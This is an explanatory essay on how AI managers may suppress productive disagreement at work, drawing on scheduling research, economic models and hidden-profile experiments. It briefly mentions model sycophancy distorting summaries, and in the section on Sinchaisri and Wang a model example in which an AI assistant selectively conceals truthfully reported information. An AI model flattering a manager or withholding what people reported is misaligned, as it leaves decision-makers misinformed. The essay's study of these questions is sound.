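# What organizations lose when AI managers suppress productive disagreement

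## What AI managers do and what productive disagreement is

In a small restaurant, the supervisor who writes the weekly shift schedule usually works alongside the people on it. A cook may object to the draft because the supplier has moved its delivery to five o'clock on Friday, which leaves that evening one person short. The supervisor may answer that the budget has no room for another shift. Whoever wins the argument, both of them now know about the delivery and the budget. In workplaces where software issues the schedule, it appears on the cook's phone, and unless the company has set up a way to object, nobody above the cook learns about the delivery until Friday.

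*Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with nine shift workers and two scheduling managers in fast food, retail and health care. Some managers who talked with workers learned things that no form collected, such as that a worker was a single mother who might need the money more. Without such conversations, workers often had no way to convey a preference, because the methods for entering their availability did not include one. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is. Software is also not the only cause, since human schedulers in the bigger workplaces could be just as hard to reach.

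An AI manager is software that does a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, relaying information, evaluating people or making decisions, with or without human sign-off. The cook's objection is an example of productive disagreement, which is disagreement that brings out information or errors and improves the decision enough to justify the time and trouble it takes. An hour's quarrel over who gets Sunday off may bring out nothing the supervisor didn't already know, in which case everyone benefits if software ends it. A company that hands scheduling to software may lose both kinds of disagreement, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much of what it lost was useful.

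### Tasks and authority

Algorithmic management is a wider term than AI manager. It means the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) describes a range from simple systems that follow fixed rules to machine-learning models. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on a survey that found such tools in wide use, lists fifteen tasks. Four instruct workers by allocating schedules and activities, assigning clients and giving task instructions. Seven monitor workers, tracking things that range from working time and speed to location, fatigue, and the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

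The list leaves out the work of carrying information between people. Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, and Botha, an adviser to the venture capital firm Sequoia, proposed automating that too in their March 2026 essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They describe a "world model" of the company that AI keeps up to date from the records employees leave as they work. It shows what people are building, what is blocked, and where the resources go. Middle managers used to pass that information up and down the hierarchy, and Block intends to do without a permanent layer of them. The essay came out weeks after Dorsey cut the company's staff by 40 percent, as Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune*. It sets out a plan, and Dorsey and Botha expect parts of it to break before they work.

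Software that does the same task can have very different levels of authority. Software that advises proposes a schedule, and the supervisor writes the real one. The cook can argue with the supervisor much as before, although the supervisor can now cite the software's proposal. Software that decides with human sign-off produces a schedule that takes effect once a person approves it. The cook can still try to persuade that person, who may not know why the schedule looks as it does. Software that decides alone puts the schedule into effect without approval, and the cook can at best ask for a change afterwards.

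*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Moore, 2026) describes a finer scale with twenty levels, on which a person may approve each decision ("in the loop"), hold a veto over it ("on the loop") or only observe ("near the loop"). For the cook, software that a person can veto falls in the same category as software that decides alone, because the schedule goes out unless somebody steps in. Even when a supervisor officially has to approve each schedule, the software decides in practice if the supervisor approves forty in ten minutes.

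### Kinds of conflict, and whether people speak

Researchers who study teams classify conflict by its subject. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work or the decision, such as whether Friday needs another cook. Relationship conflict is personal friction. Process conflict is disagreement about who does what and how the work is organized, and UC San Diego's reference entry *Process Conflict* gives delegating tasks and responsibilities as an example. A dispute over a schedule is at first process conflict, almost by definition. But the cook's reason for disputing it, the moved delivery, concerns the work itself, which makes it task conflict too, and if the two of them have clashed before, the exchange may also be personal. Because one argument can involve all three kinds, it is hard for a company to keep the useful part and drop the rest.

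DeChurch and colleagues (2013) draw another distinction, between the differences team members perceive and how they act on them. Software can stop the cook and the supervisor from arguing without changing what either of them thinks about Friday. People higher up then can't tell whether the team agrees or has only stopped arguing.

Dissent is holding or stating a view that differs from that of the majority or the manager. It is authentic when the person stating the view believes it. In devil's advocacy, a person or machine is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. People who privately disagree often go along with the majority. The withholding rate is the share of occasions on which a member who privately disagrees states the majority's answer instead.

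Employee voice means speaking up to those in charge with problems, objections or suggestions. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses "upward voice" only for input that employees volunteer to someone in a higher position, and calls withholding such input "silence". *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2019) defines voice more broadly, including formal and informal, individual and collective attempts to have a say. The broader definition matters under an AI manager because a company can keep its formal complaints procedure while employees lose the chance to talk informally with a supervisor.

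Whether people speak up depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that they will not be punished for it. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced it as a property of teams whose members believe the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". It is easy to confuse with getting along well. Edmondson distinguished it from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety notes in a summary of the paper.

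### Follett's argument for using conflict

The idea that an organization can put conflict to work goes back at least to the 1920s. In *Constructive Conflict*, the American management writer Mary Parker Follett (1925) asked personnel administrators to think of conflict as neither good nor bad, but simply as the appearance of difference. Since difference is unavoidable, she argued, "we should set it to work for us", as engineers do with friction. Their chief job is to get rid of friction, but they also need it for a belt to drive a pulley and for a locomotive's wheels to pull a train.

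Follett described three main ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up. In integration, the parties find a solution that gives both what they wanted. Her example took place in a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open for more air and Follett wanted it shut only to keep the north wind off her. They opened a window in the empty room next door.

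Follett objected to compromise partly because it hides what each side really wants. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Everyone expected to bargain the figure down, so the employers didn't learn what the women really thought they should have. Follett's first rule for integration was to put the cards on the table, with each side saying what it really wants. She complained of a friend who answered every "I don't agree with that because" with "Well, let's not fight about it" before hearing the reasons.

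All this rests on anecdote, and the library story is weaker evidence than it first seems. The readers solved their problem by finding out what each of them wanted. The clash over the window gave them a reason to ask, but a librarian who asked them both beforehand might have opened the same window next door without a clash.

### A hidden profile in miniature

This kind of asking matters most in what psychologists call a hidden profile, a decision in which the facts everyone shares favor a worse option and only facts held by individual members reveal the best one.

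Suppose a store must move its weekly delivery to Monday or Thursday. A supervisor, a stockroom worker and a cashier decide together, and every point counts the same. All three know two points for Monday: the carrier charges less, and the loading dock is free. Each also knows one point for Thursday that the others do not. The supervisor knows that an extra worker is already on duty on Thursdays, the stockroom worker knows that the cold room is full on Mondays, and the cashier knows that customers line up with returns on Mondays. Each person counts two points for Monday and one for Thursday, so all three prefer Monday. But together they know three points for Thursday, so Thursday is the better day.

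The table gives the score in each person's head, Monday first, as they share what they know.

| | Supervisor | Stockroom worker | Cashier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| After the supervisor speaks | 2–1 | 2–2 | 2–2 |
| After the stockroom worker speaks too | 2–2 | 2–2 | 2–3 |
| After the cashier speaks too | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

At the start, all three people would vote for Monday, so there is no dissent to suppress, and a manager who saw only the vote would have every reason to be confident. Nobody prefers Thursday until two people have each volunteered a fact that counts against Monday. The supervisor speaks first and still prefers Monday afterward. Groups in laboratory experiments often don't volunteer enough facts to reach that point. Many real decisions don't have this structure. When the facts everyone already knows point to the better option, a long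 discussion takes time without changing the decision.

### How an AI manager could reduce disagreement

The simplest way to suppress disagreement is to remove the meeting where it would have happened. Dorsey and Botha write that under Block's plan, the people who replace traditional managers will not spend their days in "status meetings, alignment sessions, and priority negotiations". Few employees will miss the status meetings, but people come to a priority negotiation because they want different things, and it may be the only hour of the week in which the cashier hears about the cold room.

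An AI manager can also let people speak and then filter or summarize what they say. Suppose the store's software asks all three employees for their views and writes a digest for the owner, keeping only the points that more than one person made. The digest includes both points for Monday but omits all three for Thursday, because only one person made each of them. This ordinary rule for writing summaries can exclude those points even if the system isn't biased. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, could make the problem worse if the owner has already hinted at preferring Monday.

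Upward voice, as Morrison defines it, needs someone in a higher position to receive it, and that person may be missing when software decides alone. The cook then needs contestation, the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. One route to contestation is human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change an automated decision examines it. A complaint form provides neither if no one who reads the complaints can change the schedule.

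Finally, an AI manager can make objecting risky, or make it seem pointless. Several of the tools on the OECD list could increase the risk. If software monitors the tone of calls and emails and sanctions poor performance, an employee may hesitate to write an angry message about Friday. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, found that voice and silence are nearly independent, with a correlation of only −0.15. Psychological safety related more strongly to silence, while perceived impact, the sense that one's input makes a difference, related more strongly to voice. These are associations from research on employees in general. If they also hold for employees managed by AI, a company that promises not to punish objections to its scheduling software has dealt with the fear but may still hear few objections, because employees doubt that objecting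 will change anything.

The alternative to all four is that the AI manager gathers the same information without any conflict. *AI Organizations Without Managers* (Lin, 2026) argues that human managers slant what they report upward to protect themselves, which leaves the chief executive with a sanitized picture, and that AI could assemble a truer one from messages, documents and other digital traces. Lin provides no measurements, but the comparison is fair because the human chain of command also filters information. Software could also question people directly. Lee and colleagues built a tool in which workers compare pairs of schedules and a model learns their preferences from the answers, so nobody has to confront a supervisor. In the store, a system that asked each employee for every relevant fact, and kept the ones that only one person mentioned, would arrive at Thursday without an argument.

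How far this can go depends on what gets recorded. Dorsey and Botha count discussions among the raw material of Block's world model, so a company that cuts back on discussion gives the model less to learn from. They also accept that people sense things the model cannot, including "the feeling in a room". Konjen makes a related point about evaluation, which leaves out contributions such as mentoring and informal leadership because they are hard to measure. If only one cashier knows a fact and has never had reason to mention it, no system can find it in the records, though a good question might still bring it out.

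Researchers cannot tell which of these things is happening by counting arguments, because the count falls whether the information is lost or arrives by another route. Experiments, surveys and case reports on AI managers can settle the question only if they track whether information, such as the fact about the cold room, still reaches the decision when nobody has argued over it. If it does not, they also need to identify whether the meeting, the summary, the missing listener or the employee's own reluctance kept it out.

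## Economic models of what disagreement reveals and costs

Suppose three judges each decide whether an invoice is fraudulent, and each is right 70 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least two judges are, which happens in 78.4 percent of cases (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore 8.4 percentage points more accurate than a single judge.

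The votes also show how far to trust the answer.

| Vote | Share of cases | Majority is right | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 37% | 93% | 12.5% |
| Split two to one | 63% | 70% | 87.5% |

In a split vote, the dissenter cancels out one of the other two judges, leaving the evidence of a single judge. An owner who sees the votes can spend all the checking time on the split cases, which contain seven out of eight errors. An AI manager that passes on only the majority answer hides whether the vote was split or unanimous. Every answer then looks 78.4 percent reliable, and the owner has no reason to check one before another.

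Now let the second and third judges copy the first. Accuracy falls to 70 percent, and every vote is unanimous. An owner who still takes unanimity to mean 93 percent reliability will meet about four times as many errors as expected. Partial copying does more damage than one might guess. If the second and third judges go along with the first on half the occasions when they privately disagree, the majority is right only 72.1 percent of the time. Two people have to dissent openly to overturn the first judge, and if each speaks up half the time, both do so only a quarter of the time. A withholding rate of 50 percent thus costs the group three-quarters of its advantage. (How much withholding a group can stand, its critical withholding rate, is a question for experiments with teams of AI agents.)

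Economists use models to work out the conditions under which disagreement helps or hurts. The models don't show how often real workplaces meet those conditions, but researchers can use them to decide what to look for. Here, that would be whether people formed their views independently and whether anyone above them sees that they disagree.

### Knowledge that never reaches the center

The three judges all looked at the same invoice, but in most workplaces people also know different things. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central planning, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use facts that no single mind possesses. He granted that a body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But nearly everyone has some advantage in "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine stands half idle or that a surplus could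 cover an interruption in supplies. A planner works from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter for the decision. So the planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The argument depends on change, since Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things don't continue as expected. If the restaurant's supplier always delivered at the same hour, a central scheduler could learn the hour once and never need to ask the cook about it again.

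Hayek's answer to the problem was the price system, so his argument doesn't support disagreement as such. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing why it is scarce or discussing it with anybody. Inside a store, though, space in the cold room has no price, so somebody has to say that it's full.

Applying this argument to AI managers is an inference, and only part of the argument carries over. A language model can read the messages and delivery notes that a statistician in 1945 would have reduced to a total, so the objection to statistics is somewhat weaker now. But the model still misses unrecorded facts, including those that people have a reason to keep to themselves, a problem later economists took up.

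### Why employees echo the manager

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced one such reason to how firms pay people. An Overcoming Bias blog post, *Why Yes Men*, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know a number, such as how many cooks are needed on Friday. An employee can estimate it more accurately than the boss, but only with effort that the boss can't see. Since nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check for effort only by comparing the employee's answer with the boss's own rough estimate. So the boss pays more for answers close to that estimate.

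An employee who knows nothing of the boss's estimate for Friday does best by investigating, but one who has some idea of it does better by leaning toward it. If the cook's own inquiry points to six and the boss is known to think four, the cook may report five or even four. The boss then mistakes the report for independent confirmation, as the owner did with the three copied votes. Employees in the model conform because of the incentives the firm uses to make them work, not because they are timid or eager to please. Prendergast showed that a firm may therefore do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Conformity also tends to produce more centralized decisions.

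The mechanism weakens if the truth soon comes out. Everyone knows by Saturday whether four cooks were enough, so a firm can wait a day and pay by results. The mechanism matters more for questions such as whether to open a second branch, which may take years to answer. Even then, effort and honesty need not conflict. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both. The trade-off therefore depends on firms using simpler contracts than theory allows.

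A post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection, that real bosses don't behave as the model implies they should. In the model, a boss should hide their estimate until the last moment and keep employees from comparing notes, because an employee who knows the estimate has no reason to investigate. Real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that those bosses have bosses who also judge by agreement, so it suits everyone if subordinates know what to say.

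By inference, an AI manager that scores employees' forecasts against its own would create the same incentive. But its designers could easily have it collect an employee's estimate before showing its own, which human bosses seem to find hard to do. A scheduling app that opens with the recommended number of cooks shows the software's estimate first.

Close monitoring may add to the problem. In a model by the economist Andrea Prat, observing an expert's actions can hurt an employer by encouraging the expert to act as an able person would be expected to act. Observing the consequences of those actions does not carry this risk. Many of the monitoring tools on the OECD's list record what workers do from minute to minute. They may encourage the same conformity, but this is again an inference, and it would apply mainly to jobs in which workers exercise judgment.

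Employees may also disagree in order to look talented, as *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, describes. When only the employee knows how good their information is, defying the boss's instruction suggests that it is very good. A manager who rewards dissent regardless of its merit will get more of this defiance. Argyres and Mui, in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, propose that organizations set "logic-based and balanced" rules for how members may object, so that people with something to report can speak up more easily and opportunists gain less from doing so.

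### Advocates and reluctant colleagues

A firm can also arrange for people to disagree. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why it might hire two people to argue opposite sides even when one impartial investigator looks cheaper. They assumed that the firm can't observe effort and can reward people only according to the decision that follows.

For example, an owner is deciding whether to lengthen a store's opening hours, shorten them or leave them alone. Anyone who looks for evidence in favor of longer hours has a 40 percent chance of finding it, and the same is true for shorter hours. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the owner follows it. If both kinds or neither turn up, the owner leaves the hours alone. The owner can't pay a bonus when the hours stay the same, because they also stay the same when nobody has looked for evidence.

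A single analyst who looks for only one kind of evidence has a 40 percent chance of a bonus. Looking for both kinds doubles the work but raises the chance to only 48 percent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence from the second search would often cancel evidence from the first. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, the second would add nothing. With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the hours change in the direction that advocate argued for. If one advocate is searching, the other has a 24 percent chance of a bonus by searching too and no chance otherwise. The same bonus therefore gives three times as much incentive for the second search, since it adds 24 percentage points instead of eight.

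When a firm uses two opposing advocates, each wants to hide evidence that helps the other side, and the firm has to pay both. The argument for using two also fails if the firm can tie pay directly to the evidence found, because it could then give one investigator a bonus for each finding. Dewatripont and Tirole wrote about people, but a software agent needs no bonus to run a second search. A company that sets two AI agents to argue therefore needs some other justification, perhaps the risk of sycophancy in a single agent.

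Employers choose who advises them as well as what incentives those advisers have. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, compared two kinds of adviser. One shares the leader's aims but has imprecise information, or much the same information as the leader. The other is more biased but has independent or more precise information. Neither is always the better choice. A loyal adviser who reads the same reports as the leader adds little new information, much like one of the three judges copying another's vote.

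*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) shows how disagreement can be useful even when nobody voices it. In its model, one person selects a project and another carries it out. Each has a favorite, and "dissent" means only that their favorites differ. Suppose a store owner prefers Monday deliveries. If the stockroom worker does too, the owner can choose Monday regardless of the facts and still count on willing work. But a worker who prefers Thursday will put little effort into Monday deliveries without some reason to think Monday is better. The owner then has to consider the facts, because a bad choice means half-hearted work. If the owner still chooses Monday despite that risk, the worker can infer that the case for it is strong.

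Landier and colleagues weigh these benefits against the motivation lost when people carry out projects they dislike. The best amount of dissent depends on how much useful information the decision-maker has and how much the work depends on enthusiasm. If software carries out the work, it will presumably do Monday and Thursday equally well, so the owner loses a reason to look at the facts. This inference goes beyond the model. If it is right, no record of meetings or complaints would show the loss, because the stockroom worker never had to say anything.

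### Learning too fast from a common source

People who work together for years also grow more alike. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates how this affects what an organization knows. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Fifty individuals each start with random beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some blank. The organization's official beliefs, called its "code", start out blank.

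In each period, individuals who differ from the code on some point adopt the belief in the code with a fixed probability. The code moves toward the beliefs of individuals whose beliefs are currently more accurate than those in the code. Nobody observes reality directly, and individuals learn from one another only through the code. Eventually everyone believes the same things, some of them false, and learning stops.

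March ran each version 80 times and found that organizations ended up knowing more when individuals learned slowly from the code. Quick learners gain at first, because the code is on average closer to the truth than they are. But the code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it, and quick learners soon stop differing. The best results by far came when the code learned quickly and individuals learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Fast learners got most of the benefit from new knowledge that came mostly from slow learners, so individuals had no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly.

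Uniformity does more harm when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping each period. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of random guessing, because everyone had come to believe the same things. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period with random newcomers kept accuracy moderate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were sometimes right where the code was wrong.

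An AI system that every employee consults could act as the code does in March's simulations. Block's planned "world model" would learn quickly from its staff and, if they rely on it, teach them quickly too. When individuals in the simulations learned fast, a code that also learned fast did worse than a slower one, so a better-informed AI might not be a remedy. This inference has a weak point, because the simulated code has no direct access to reality, while software can read sales figures and temperature sensors. Where the AI can check its beliefs against such data, it depends less on people who think differently.

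A recent simulation also ends in decline, but for nearly the opposite reason to March's model, in which members become too similar to learn anything new. Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis modeled software teams working with AI over five years, as the McCombs School of Business reported in *AI: Not Always a Team Player*. Productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, began to fall after six months, and three years later was only about three times the starting level. AI had helped individuals specialize until they had trouble explaining their work to one another, and the team forgot shared knowledge faster than it built it. Whether a company's teams become too similar or too specialized, if either happens, probably depends on whether its AI gives everyone the same answers or helps each person go deeper into a separate job. Both results follow from assumptions about how people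 learn, not from measurements of real teams.

### When a firm wants the facts without the preferences

In all of these models, the firm wants to hear what its people know. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) found that the firm sometimes doesn't want to hear what they would prefer.

In the paper's example, two regional managers must adjust their operating plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and each privately prefers a stronger or milder adjustment than headquarters would choose. An AI assistant has a forecast that determines how large the adjustment should be. The assistant announces something about the forecast to both managers, each manager sends it a report that nobody can verify, and it forwards the reports unchanged. The managers then choose their actions separately.

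Call the managers' actions a₁ and a₂. The firm's target for the first manager is H₁, which is the size of the adjustment the forecast calls for, with a plus or minus sign for the local direction. The manager's own target, D₁, is the same thing made larger or smaller by the private leaning. The first manager wants to keep this loss small:

(1 − γ)(a₁ − D₁)² + γ(a₁ − a₂)²

The firm's loss has the same two ingredients, but with its own targets:

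½(1 − γ)[(a₁ − H₁)² + (a₂ − H₂)²] + γ(a₁ − a₂)²

The weight on coordination, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, each manager should just fit their plan to the local situation, and when it is near 1, matching the two plans matters most.

Managers exaggerate because their colleague meets them only part of the way. With γ at 0.2, the colleague moves by only one-sixth of what they believe the manager's target to be. To move the colleague to a target of 0.5, the manager would have to convince them that the target is 3. But the manager can't claim any number they like, because the colleague knows that only two leanings exist. A manager with the stronger leaning can't credibly claim a bigger one, and so reports honestly. A manager with the milder leaning can tell the truth or pose as the stronger type, and picks whichever claim moves the colleague closer to the manager's true target.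 If the private leaning shifts the target by 1 in either direction, the choice works out as follows.

| Forecast | Honest claim | Exaggerated claim | Belief the mild manager would like to create | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 | Honesty |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Exaggeration |

When the forecast is high, exaggerating moves the colleague closer to where the manager wants them, whereas at a low forecast it would move them too far. Managers still report the local direction truthfully throughout this range, because lying about it would move the colleague the wrong way. With a precise, high forecast, the firm therefore loses information about preferences but not about the facts.

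Whether this hurts the firm depends on γ. A manager who knows the colleague's leaning can better predict the colleague's plan, which helps the two plans fit together. But the manager also shifts toward that leaning, which the firm doesn't share. Sinchaisri and Wang showed that the gain from better prediction outweighs the harm from this shift when γ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and that the reverse is true above it. This holds as long as both types of manager want to move in the direction the firm wants and differ only over how far.

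Below the threshold, the firm can gain by making its forecast less precise. In one example, with γ again at 0.2, the assistant announces most forecasts exactly but groups together all those from about 1.10 to 1.30. The managers then act on the average, 1.2, at which honesty is just worthwhile. Above the threshold, the firm does best to disclose the whole forecast and collect only the local facts, even when the managers would have revealed their preferences honestly.

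Workers can end up worse off than if they had talked directly with no forecast. They value having a colleague accommodate them more than the firm does, so when coordination matters little, the firm may accept losing workers' reports of their preferences even when that loss hurts them more than the forecast helps them. If both workers have to agree before the firm can introduce the assistant, the firm may need to make the forecast vague over a wider range.

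The effects are small in the cases Sinchaisri and Wang calculated. With γ at 0.3, and both types of manager agreeing with the firm on direction, sharing the full forecast cuts the firm's loss by about 3.3 percent compared with direct talk. Designing the disclosure optimally adds about 0.07 percent. The design matters more when some managers want to go the opposite way from the firm and coordination is very important (γ = 0.9). Compared with full disclosure, it then cuts the firm's loss by 4.9 percent and raises the workers' average loss by about 3.7 percent.

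Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human intermediary with the same information and the same ability to commit to a policy could do everything the AI assistant does. The benefit in their basic model comes from the forecast and how the firm releases it.

The timing of the release also matters. Suppose the forecast will turn out to be either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, and the firm wants only the local facts. If the assistant announces 0.5 first, a manager with the milder leaning wants to move in the opposite direction from the firm and has a reason to misreport local conditions. If the assistant asks for the report first, the manager has to allow for both possibilities. The larger forecast counts for more because it involves a larger adjustment, so the manager does better by reporting honestly. Every fact still reaches the colleague, and the forecast arrives in time for the decision.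 The result assumes that the two leanings are equally common and that managers know in advance how the assistant will release the forecast.

Working together repeatedly can make a manager more or less honest. A manager who poses as the stronger type in the first period still faces the colleague's response in the second. If later forecasts are likely to be low, that response will be greater than the manager wants, so the manager does better by being honest from the start. High expected forecasts make posing more tempting.

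Sinchaisri and Wang also let the assistant decide what to pass on, with a separate processor for each manager's message. Forwarding everything unchanged is still an equilibrium, meaning neither processor gains by changing its behavior alone. In some cases the firm does slightly better with selective forwarding, and in one example the assistant conceals local conditions that the managers reported truthfully.

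These results assume that the managers reason perfectly about one another and settle on whichever pattern of reporting suits the firm best. They also assume that a preference carries no information about the work, and Sinchaisri and Wang limit their conclusions to private objectives, not expertise. In a workplace, an objection often reflects both, as the cook's objection to the Friday schedule did. A firm that told its assistant to pass on facts and drop preferences would have to rely on the assistant to ask people the reasons for their preferences.

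## Experiments on dissent and hidden information in human groups

The three employees choosing a delivery day would have picked Thursday if they had told one another everything they knew. Psychologists have been testing since the 1980s whether real groups share information this fully. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which students were asked to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The students first read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four.

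Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. The rest were neutral. In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. For B, each member often read all four good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the members still had every fact, and Stasser and Titus had warned them that they might not all have read the same information.

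When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose A, compared with only 18 percent when members had to pool their facts. Discussion didn't correct the mistake in the groups steered toward B, where the share of members who preferred B rose from 61 percent beforehand to 75 percent afterward. After the discussion, members also remembered more of the winning option's good points, most of which everyone had already read.

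### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Shared facts come up more often than private ones partly because more people can mention them, and this would happen even if nobody were timid or biased. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30 percent chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they have read. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30 percent of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because it stays out of the discussion only if all four fail to mention it. In a group of eight, the shared fact comes up 94 percent of the time, while the private one still comes up only 30 percent of the time.

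Stasser and Titus argued that preferences bias the discussion further, because people more easily recall facts that support their current choice and expect to use a meeting to argue for it. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes another advantage of common facts. Other members can confirm a fact they also know, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant. In a hidden profile, these effects all favor the wrong option.

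Discussing facts that every member already knows does little to improve a group's decisions. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. According to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The summary also links larger groups with longer discussions and a greater proportion of facts known to every member. A company can't use these results to estimate how often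 it faces such a decision, because the researchers choose the facts in the laboratory so that the ones everyone knows are misleading.

### Groups that disagree

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, so in some groups they steered two members toward B and the other two toward C. Of the 17 such groups that reached a decision, only 12 percent chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups steered toward B alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A without full information had at least two members who preferred A at the start.

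This was a poor test, though, because people didn't always draw the conclusion their facts were meant to suggest. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a later calculation that at most 15 of the experiment's 57 groups began with the intended pattern of preferences.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, had groups of three choose one of three candidates for a professorship, and sorted the groups by which candidates the members really preferred at the start. No group found the best candidate when all three members began with the same preference, and 5 percent did when one member differed from the other two. When each member preferred a different candidate, 50 percent succeeded. But with only three candidates, one member of each of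 these groups must already have preferred the best one, so the result could come from the disagreement or simply from having someone there who was right.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated these two possibilities by adding a fourth candidate. With four to choose from, three people can each prefer a different candidate and all be wrong. Students played the selection committee of an airline that needed a long-haul pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as a good ability to concentrate or a reputation as a know-it-all, and candidate C was the best.

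| | Good and bad points each member read | Good and bad points the group had in total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Options A, B and D each had four good points, which everyone read, and six bad points, each of which went to only one member. For option C, everyone read the three bad points and one good one, while each of the other six good points went to only one member. In a pretest, 87 percent of the students who read everything chose C, compared with 11 percent of those who read only one member's share.

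In the main experiment, participants studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything in. The experimenters formed groups of three based on those preferences. They told each group that every member knew something the others didn't and that one candidate was clearly the best. The group had to reach a unanimous decision. It had no time limit and had a chance to win a music voucher if it chose correctly. A comparison set of groups had full information from the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues dropped 14 groups because of problems with the video recordings, which left 135.

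| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The 26 percent is the most surprising figure, because nobody in those groups favored C at the start. One correct dissenter helped far more, even though that person had read as many bad points about C as good ones and couldn't have proved alone that C was best. The extent of the disagreement made almost no difference. Groups with a single dissenter succeeded 44 percent of the time, and groups in which all three members differed succeeded 43 percent of the time.

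### What the disagreement changed

In the videos, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. They brought up 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent, and they repeated facts about twice as often. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no facts and finished once they saw that their preferences matched. Groups that disagreed also showed less bias toward common facts or facts that supported the speaker's preference. On a scale where 0.5 means no bias, they scored 0.55, and groups that agreed scored 0.63.

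Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a mediation analysis to find out whether these differences explain the better decisions. It tests whether the link between disagreement and success shrinks after accounting for how much the group talked about C. Among groups in which nobody preferred C, the coefficient for that link fell from 0.235 to 0.063, which is not reliably different from zero. Disagreement therefore seems to have helped these groups by getting them to talk more about C.

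They talked about C more because they talked more about everyone. Once the analysis included the overall intensity of discussion, the reduction in bias explained almost nothing more. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still doubt that longer discussion alone is enough to improve decisions, because earlier experiments had produced more intense discussions without better decisions. The researchers also controlled only who disagreed, not how long anybody talked, so some other effect of disagreement could have produced both the long discussions and the good decisions.

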